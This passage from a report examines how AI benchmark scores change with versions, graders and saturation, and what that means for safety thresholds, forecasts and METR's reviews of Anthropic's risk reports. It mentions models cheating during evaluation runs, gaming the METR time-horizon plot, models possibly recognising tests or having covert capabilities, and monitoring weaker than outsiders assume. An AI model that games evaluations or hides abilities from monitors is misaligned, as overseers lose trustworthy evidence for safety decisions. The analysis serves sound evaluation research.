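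Epoch AI's current setup has several features that could change a score. The model can run commands and edit files but has no internet access. It can use up to 2 million tokens, not counting stored text that the system reuses. Epoch AI also deletes each project's history after the bug report so that a model can't copy the human fix.

Scores published under the name SWE-bench Verified have covered different numbers of tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its systems. Some need network access, for example, and others need conflicting software versions. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then repaired the rest and ran all 500 for later models.

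The possible effect is easy to calculate. If a model passes x of the n tasks that an evaluator ran, its score on the full set of N tasks must lie between

x ÷ N  and  (x + N − n) ÷ N

A model that passed 368 of Epoch's 484 tasks would score 76.0%. On all 500 tasks, it could score anywhere from 73.6% to 76.8%, so it might miss a 75% threshold. The real difference is probably much smaller. When Epoch AI checked another leaderboard's results for GPT-5 Mini, leaving out the 16 tasks missing from its own set changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. A contract with a threshold near the expected score should still state the number of tasks and how to score any that fail to run. The cautious rule for a safety trigger is to count those tasks as passed.

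### How OSWorld's tasks changed

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use a desktop computer, for example to edit a spreadsheet or find a flight. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released it in April 2024 after more than 400 hours of checks, but companies and other users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. About ten people spent roughly two months fixing them, and the lab released the corrected benchmark in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified.

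XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gives several reasons for the repairs. Websites had changed their layouts or begun blocking automated visitors. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some graders rejected good work. In one task, an agent had to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the grader did not accept both ways of treating the empty line between them. In other tasks, the setup script began typing before the program had finished loading.

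The lab says it mainly changed the graders, to keep scores as continuous as possible, and edited instructions only when necessary. Epoch AI's review found that the update had changed most of the instructions as well as the graders. Both accounts can be true only if most of the instructions needed editing. The review also found that the maintainers had changed about 10% of the instructions since the update, and that about 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, whose content can change without the maintainers doing anything.

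The announcement doesn't compare the same model on the old and new tasks, so it doesn't show how much the repairs changed scores. The best system in the new results, CoACT-1, reached 60.76%. OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take, so a comparison with an older o3 score would need the same step limit. Scores also depend on the agent's tools. Epoch AI estimated that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal and a further 30% largely with scripts. Agents that can run code score considerably higher on the leaderboard.

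The human baseline has the same problem. XLANG Lab divided CoACT-1's score by about 72%, the success rate of people in the original study, and calculated that it had reached 84.4% of human performance. Those people worked on the tasks before they were repaired, and faults that have since been corrected may have caused some of their failures. If people would score 80% on the repaired version, CoACT-1 would be at 76% of human performance.

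XLANG Lab called its new version of OSWorld an "in-place upgrade" and kept the data at the same address. On the benchmark's page, *OSWorld*, the maintainers ask users of the latest version to compare their results with the new results. But Epoch AI noticed that people still mostly call it "OSWorld", so readers often can't tell from the name which version a report used.

The maintainers released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on it, the same figure that settled the AI Digest forecast for OSWorld at the end of 2025. Astra spent roughly 40 minutes on each of the new tasks, while most of the original ones would take a person a few minutes. Recording both results only as "OSWorld, 72.6%" would therefore wrongly suggest that AI had made no progress in between.

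### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena has no answer key, so its scoring rule is a statistical model of how people vote. The model, called Bradley-Terry, gives each AI system a strength β and assumes that the chance of system A beating system B is

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Arena then calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes. It reports them on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a system with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the votes between them.

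To adjust for voters' taste for long or heavily formatted answers, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Arena, introduced style control. It compares the two answers on four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. For each feature f, the difference is

z = (f_A − f_B) ÷ (f_A + f_B)

which LMSYS then normalises. Dividing by the total makes a difference of 20 tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and for very little between answers of 500 and 520. The model of voting becomes

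P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄))

where each γ is the estimated effect of one feature. Length had by far the largest, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two systems are equally strong and their formatting is the same, an advantage of one unit on the normalised length scale gives the longer answer about a 56% chance of winning.

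The adjustment changed the rankings of 28 August 2024 considerably. The table shows some models' ranks with and without style control, both overall and for "Hard Prompts", a category of harder questions.

| Model | Overall | Hard Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp 0827 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
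| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

On Hard Prompts, ChatGPT-4o-latest ranked first alone without style control, but tied for first with two competitors when LMSYS applied style control. A bet on which company led that category would have needed a rule for ties only if it used the style-controlled ranking. The overall leader was the same with or without style control.

As LMSYS acknowledged, style control relies on observational votes rather than an experiment, so it cannot fully separate an answer's length from its quality. Explaining reasoning step by step, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, and the adjustment may attribute part of that improvement to length. The unadjusted ranking is therefore a fair measure of what voters preferred, but the adjusted ranking is an imperfect measure of why they preferred it.

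Arena later made style control the default for ordinary chat. Its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, doesn't record the switch, but the switch had probably happened by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced that its separate search leaderboard would default to plain Bradley-Terry because style had different effects there. Someone who recorded "first on Arena" in 2024 and again in 2026 may therefore have copied two different rankings, which is why the Polymarket contracts specify the setting.

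Specifying the setting isn't enough, because Arena also changes which votes it counts. In July 2025, it revised how it adjusts for some models appearing more often than others, and strengthened a filter for repeated prompts that removes around 10% of votes. In May 2026, it added votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and announced that it would gradually include votes from as far back as March. It corrected these votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. A model's score could therefore change later without any change to the model.

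### Rebasing the Artificial Analysis index

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number, so it can change whenever any of them does. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, the testing company, is a weighted average,

I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a model's score on one test and each w is that test's weight. Replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's index, though not by the same amount. When Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 in January 2026, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat.

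By August, Claude Opus 5 led with 63. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, which dropped the saturated science test GPQA Diamond, added two tests of professional work and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. Version 4.3 followed later that month, with harder terminal tasks and a new test of office automation. The table compares scores before and after both updates. TNW gives GPT-6 Astra's earlier score and compares it with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5's earlier score, published in August, and all the later scores come from Artificial Analysis.

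| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

A commitment that applied at "60 or more on the Intelligence Index" would have covered all four models at the start of September and none by the end. The ranking also changed. GPT-6 Astra was level with its predecessor on the old version, but on the new one it was six points ahead and had caught up with Claude Fable 5.1.

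The only reliable way to compare an old model with a new one is to run both on the same version of the benchmark. Applying one conversion factor to the old scores, as economists often do to join two versions of a price index measured at the same date, would work badly here. Subtracting 12 points from every old score would give a result four points too low for GPT-6 Astra and two points too high for GPT-5.6 Sol.

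The index's graders also change, sometimes because a developer withdraws the grading model. Artificial Analysis has used three grading models from two companies since January 2026 for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The latest change, in August, also affected two other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point in that update, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Someone using the index to choose between two close models should be cautious about a difference of that size if the scores come from different versions.

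Even within one version of the index, a model's published component scores can stop adding up to its total score. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating on one test, AA-Briefcase, when it adds the model to the index, but the separately published rating can still change. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a gallery of models with their index scores, therefore copies the total directly instead of calculating it from the components.

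### Corrections with and without notice

Most of the changes above were announced corrections, and several clearly improved the test. Users should want maintainers to fix graders that reject good work. Announcements help most if they include what changed, when, and whether old scores are still comparable. Epoch AI does this well. After its February upgrade, it listed three smaller updates by date and version, and said for each that it did not expect existing scores to change. XLANG Lab also published a log of its repairs to OSWorld.

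Renaming a score when its definition changes also helps readers notice the change. In October 2026, Arena changed how it measures an agent's handling of failed commands. The old score, "Bash Recovery", reflected how quickly a model recovered from a failure, so a model that never failed got no credit. The new one, "Bash Reliability", counts failures per command. Arena had made a similar change to its "Steerability" score two weeks earlier but kept the name. That score had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Arena announced both changes, but anyone comparing Steerability scores from August and October would have to find the notice to learn that they measure different things.

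On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but its notice doesn't explain why. xAI's footnote on MASK-Rectified included no score linking it to the original test. Jigsaw didn't keep fixed versions of Perspective when it retrained the model.

The scores in a developer's own announcement can also change after publication. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI gave for Claude Fable 5.1, a competitor's model, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. That may explain why it had several figures to choose from,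 but readers need to know which setup produced each one. It isn't clear from TNW's account whether OpenAI marked the edits on the page.

OpenAI's draft for journalists also put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, while the published post gives 99.9%. These scores match ARC Prize's adapter results at maximum and high reasoning effort respectively, so OpenAI may have switched to the setting with the better score. Readers can work this out only because ARC Prize published the results for every setting it ran. When such results aren't available, the safest course is to save a dated copy of the page and the evaluator's settings on the day of the decision.

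## Noticing when a test can no longer rule anything out

A correct, fully documented score can still be useless for a safety decision if the test has become too easy. This problem affects attempts to rule out a dangerous ability before it affects most other uses of a benchmark. A low score on a hard test is evidence that a model lacks the ability, but once a test is so easy that harmless models also score high, a high score doesn't show whether a model has it.

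Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. On a hard test, 95% of models with the ability would pass, and so would 20% of models without it. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.80) ≈ 2.6%

A few years later, models have improved so much that 90% of the harmless ones pass as well. A new model will probably pass too, and the chance that it is dangerous is then

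(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 31%

The evaluator started at 30%, so the test was barely worth running.

A test can lose its ability to rule out a danger long before scores get near the maximum. If models that clearly can't help anyone build a weapon score 60%, a score of 60% no longer rules out that the next model could, though the test may remain useful for ranking models for years. An evaluator can watch for this by writing down in advance the highest score that would support ruling out the danger, then checking whether models known to be harmless have exceeded it.

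### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues' study of 60 benchmarks is the most systematic evidence on how common saturation is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and up-to-date results, then added widely cited tests and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones.

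For each benchmark, they compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The saturation index S is near 1 when the top five models are so close that chance could explain the gap, and near 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or more.

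New benchmarks were saturated only a little less often than old ones. The share was 42.9% for those released in the previous two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were saturated less often, as were those written by experts. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

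The figure of 29 depends on how the researchers counted questions. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Take a benchmark with 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 85%. Its saturation index is 0.79 (high) if it is counted as 20 questions, but 0.01 (close to none) if it is counted as 400. When the researchers used the full count for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

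The index also doesn't show whether scores are low enough to rule out an ability, because it compares them with one another rather than with a threshold. Five models tied at 40% would get a high index, but the test could still rule out an ability if a model that had it would score 80%. (Akhtar and colleagues call a tie far below the ceiling "stagnation", though they find it hard to separate from saturation in practice.) Five models spread between 75% and 95% might get a low index, but if human experts score 30%, the test can't rule out expert-level ability in any of them. Someone checking a rule-out should therefore compare the scores with the threshold too.

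### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%, but the scale for METR's time horizon has no upper limit because it measures length of task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. Forecasters and safety teams have both relied heavily on this metric.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if three people took 2, 4 and 8 hours, it is

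(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4 hours

Where METR has no reliable completion times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated or ran out of tokens.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results. The chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic function of log t. When t equals h, P is one half. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon will succeed on 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

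When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. METR also recommends comparing the model with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, since experienced staff would often be faster. At a 50% horizon, the model's chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

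A 50% success rate may be the wrong threshold for ruling something out, because an attacker who can try many times might accept a 10% success rate. With k at 1, a model succeeds 10% of the time on tasks nine times as long as its 50% horizon, which is 108 hours for a model with a 12-hour horizon. Repeated attempts help less if the model always fails on some tasks, as GPT-5 did, but the 50% horizon still understates what a patient attacker could do.

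### What a new task suite did to old estimates

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which used the same method with a larger set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. With the weaker models lower and the stronger ones higher, progress looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. Over a year, that is the difference between

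2^(365 ÷ 165) ≈ 4.6-fold growth

and

2^(365 ÷ 131) ≈ 6.9-fold growth

although no model had changed.

METR's progress report for February already described the larger suite as "now nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. METR (2026) explained that results were becoming more sensitive to how the curves were fitted as the suite saturated, and that other reasonable methods would lower recent estimates by up to 35%. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no estimate.

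### Why a few long tasks leave the upper bound loose

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. To see the problem, set k to 1 and suppose that a suite's hardest tasks all take people 16 hours. If a model solves a share p of them, the formula gives

h = 16 × p ÷ (1 − p)

The table shows what different results would imply, ignoring the shorter tasks, which such a model nearly always solves. The ranges are 95% intervals.

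| 16-hour tasks | Solved | Range for the true success rate | Range for the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 54% to 77% | 19 to 54 hours |
| 6 | 4 | 30% to 90% | 7 to 144 hours |
| 6 | 6 | 61% to 100% | 25 hours, with no upper limit |

Both suites give a best estimate of 32 hours for a model that solves two thirds of the tasks. If a company had promised stronger safeguards at 100 hours, the suite with 60 long tasks could rule out that the model had reached that threshold. The suite with six could not, because its upper estimate is 144 hours. Once a model solves every long task, there are no failures to bring the curve down, so the suite can't rule out any threshold, however high.

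METR's intervals have widened in this way. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and the lower end is less than half of it. Cotra, who works at METR, also notes that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

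METR did not believe that the upper end of its estimated range for Opus 4.5 reflected the model's real ability, and attributed it to the shortage of long tasks. That reading is sensible for someone drawing a trend line, who mainly needs the middle of the range. But someone ruling out a capability needs the upper end, and can't lower it just because it seems implausible. The lower end can show that a model has already crossed a threshold.

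Small samples also make the horizon easier to push up. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two more successes would raise the result noticeably. In the formula above, going from 7 successes out of 14 to 9 raises the horizon by 80%, though METR's full calculation also includes shorter tasks, which would reduce the effect. Many of the 14 were hacking challenges and machine learning problems, which developers train on anyway for commercial reasons. A model's horizon could therefore rise by several hours without the model improving much at other work.

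### How far to trust the units

The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong user, reanalysed METR's data with that uncertainty included. This widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A forecaster can therefore rely on the trend more than a company can rely on a threshold set at a fixed number of hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the trend too.

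Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether tasks that take humans longer are always harder for AI. METR assumes in fitting its curve that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship above 16 hours matters most for current models, but it is the hardest to check because so few tasks are that long.

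### The November 2026 update

METR's next revision added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

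This fits the earlier estimate fairly well. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6, and growth at that rate from 12 hours would give

12 × 2^(7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 46 hours

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two results come from different suites and the first could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. One working week is near the top of that range.

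METR also added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays *MIT Technology Review*'s report on two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, works best where a computer can check the answer, which may be why models are further ahead in coding and mathematics.

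Unlike the coding tasks, these tasks are still hard enough to help rule something out. If a model can't design a useful evaluation, that is some evidence that it can't yet run an AI research programme by itself. But a person has to grade every answer, and graders can disagree or be too strict.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In biology, models passed the human baseline while some developers were still using that baseline to describe their models as safe. The Virology Capabilities Test, from April 2025, has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists several statements, and the model must pick all the correct ones, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

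xAI reported in July 2026 that Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% without safeguards, almost three times the experts' average. It describes the virology test and similar ones as "safety-threshold evaluations" and the model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold". But the card does not state a threshold for the virology test or for any other biology or chemistry test in it. On the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, Grok 4.5 scored 90.9% and 87.3%. The framework then in force had no numerical limit either. A reader therefore can't tell whether the threshold is 70%, 95% or something other than a score.

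xAI's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. It infers from the results that the model would give limited practical help to "an already-trained actor". Other companies' thresholds are often about novices, who have more to learn from a model that troubleshoots experiments better than most specialists. A novice might still fail for lack of practical skill, which a written test doesn't measure, so 65.5% does not prove that Grok 4.5 is dangerous. It does mean that this test can't support a claim that the model lacks expert knowledge.

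xAI has a better argument in its safeguards. With these on, Grok 4.5 correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of chemistry requests, and it complied with only 0.73% of forbidden requests during attempts to bypass its safeguards. A company could reasonably release a knowledgeable model on that basis. But this is an argument that the safeguards work, and it would be clearer if xAI did not also describe the model as below an unstated threshold.

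The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what passing this test would mean. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If an AI model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the estimate rose to 1.5%. Over ten years at a constant rate, these would add up to

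1 − (1 − 0.003)^10 ≈ 3%

and

1 − (1 − 0.015)^10 ≈ 14%

Most of the experts expected this after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done it in April 2025. The experts also judged that model safeguards and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%.

The 1.5% is the experts' opinion about a hypothetical situation, which they may have pictured happening in the 2030s. A forecaster who imagines a model passing in 2032 may also imagine cheaper laboratory equipment and much more capable AI agents, and might give a lower figure for a model that passes in 2025 without them. On the other hand, models have since gone well past the level in the question. The institute's method is still valuable because attaching an estimate of harm to a score before the result is known makes it harder for anyone to decide afterwards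 that the score never mattered.

### Staff surveys in place of tests

Anthropic faced the same problem with tests of whether its models could automate AI research. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, so in its February 2026 risk report Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of its own staff. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

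Surveying staff can help because people who use a model every day see failures that a benchmark misses, and they can judge long projects that would be too expensive to turn into test items. But METR (2026), which reviewed that part of the report, found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

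A bigger sample would fix only part of this, because the survey measures what staff believe. If they all share a blind spot, surveying a hundred of them will produce the same wrong answer as surveying ten.

METR thought it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key areas, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those areas since its release. In an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The absence of public reports is evidence, but it arrives after the release that the assessment was supposed to inform. METR asked Anthropic to find indicators that would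 give earlier warning.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August 2026 (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month includes revised thresholds for both automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the research threshold if Anthropic observes or expects its overall AI progress to be at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

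This threshold concerns the outcome itself, so it remains usable even if a single test saturates, but someone still has to measure progress. METR did so with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. If the benchmarks in such an index saturate, the index can understate progress, just as a single saturated test would.

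Cotra used a simple model to check whether staff estimates were consistent with this. Doubling overall progress would require software improvements to come perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast, because computing power also contributes and had not sped up. If research labour L and computing for experiments C matter equally, the rate of software improvement is proportional to

√(L × C)

With C unchanged, a two- to threefold increase requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raised this to around 10 because new ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimate of required labour depends largely on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much as computing, a threefold increase would take about 5 times the labour.

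In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it already has. The disagreement shows that even when both sides accept a doubling, they can differ on whether a threshold of this kind has been met, because they may compare with different earlier periods or credit AI with different shares of the increase.

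### Safeguards as a precaution

A developer that can't rule out a capability can act as if the model has it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards against biological and chemical weapons without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out the risk for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology, also without definitive evidence.

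This is the most defensible response to a saturated test, because being wrong mostly means that legitimate users get some unnecessary refusals. The company no longer needs to show an upper bound on what the model can do, but it does need evidence that its safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen conversations, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its rating of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

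A developer that accepts, as a precaution, that its model may help people make known weapons must still decide whether it can help with novel ones. That question needs a harder test, and experts can't easily write an answer key for a weapon nobody has made. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied on a comparison with an earlier model that it had already judged to be below the threshold for novel weapons.

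### METR's partial agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's August report also covers the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Its argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so it too depends on ruling something out. Anthropic lists among the limitations that this claim may be wrong and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

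Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

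The agreement is therefore fragile. If limited ability is the main reason to believe a model is safe, that conclusion stops holding as models improve, and METR's own tests of ability were near saturation for much of 2026. An argument based on good monitoring or reliable alignment could still hold for a more capable model, but METR did not find those parts convincing enough.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not check the company's underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review. This suggests that the criticism reflects METR's own views.

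METR had much more access for its next two publications, both on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be reached before the risk is high. But even with private data, METR could not rule out that the models had crossed it.

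The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, though METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect. Methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI aren't settled, and outside researchers can't improve on an evaluator's reasoning unless they can see it. Even a saturated benchmark has the advantage that anyone can look at the questions and see that they have become too easy.

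## Writing a threshold or forecast that survives the loss of its benchmark

A threshold can be a number or a judgement. Outsiders can check a number, but it may lose its meaning. A judgement stays relevant for longer, but whoever makes it can change the standard. Magic's policy used a number, while xAI began with numbers and later switched to judgement.

Lawyers call this the choice between rules and principles. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues apply it to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and add more rules over time. They acknowledge that if their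 assumptions are wrong, it might be better to have more rules from the start. Their case depends on the oversight, because without it developers would judge their own compliance.

Current company frameworks leave a lot to the developer's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most frameworks used phrases like "as appropriate" for major actions such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, but an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken commitments this vague.

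### Describing the capability in words and testing it with scores

A drafter can combine the two forms by describing the capability in words and listing dated benchmark results as evidence. If a benchmark fails, the drafter needs to replace only the evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses, which is a good reason to write the threshold in terms of capability.

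METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier, has this form. The developer fills in the capabilities and publishes two scores for each. The "early warning threshold" is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score.

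Suppose these scores are 40% and 70% on some test. A model that scores 30% is below the threshold, one that scores 75% probably has the capability, and one that scores 55% needs closer study. Staff judgement then matters mostly in the middle range. A careful draft would also let experts overrule a low score if they saw the model help a novice, but would not let the company dismiss a high score just because it doubted the test. The draft therefore needs rules, agreed in advance, for when a test stops counting.

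### How contracts survived the end of LIBOR

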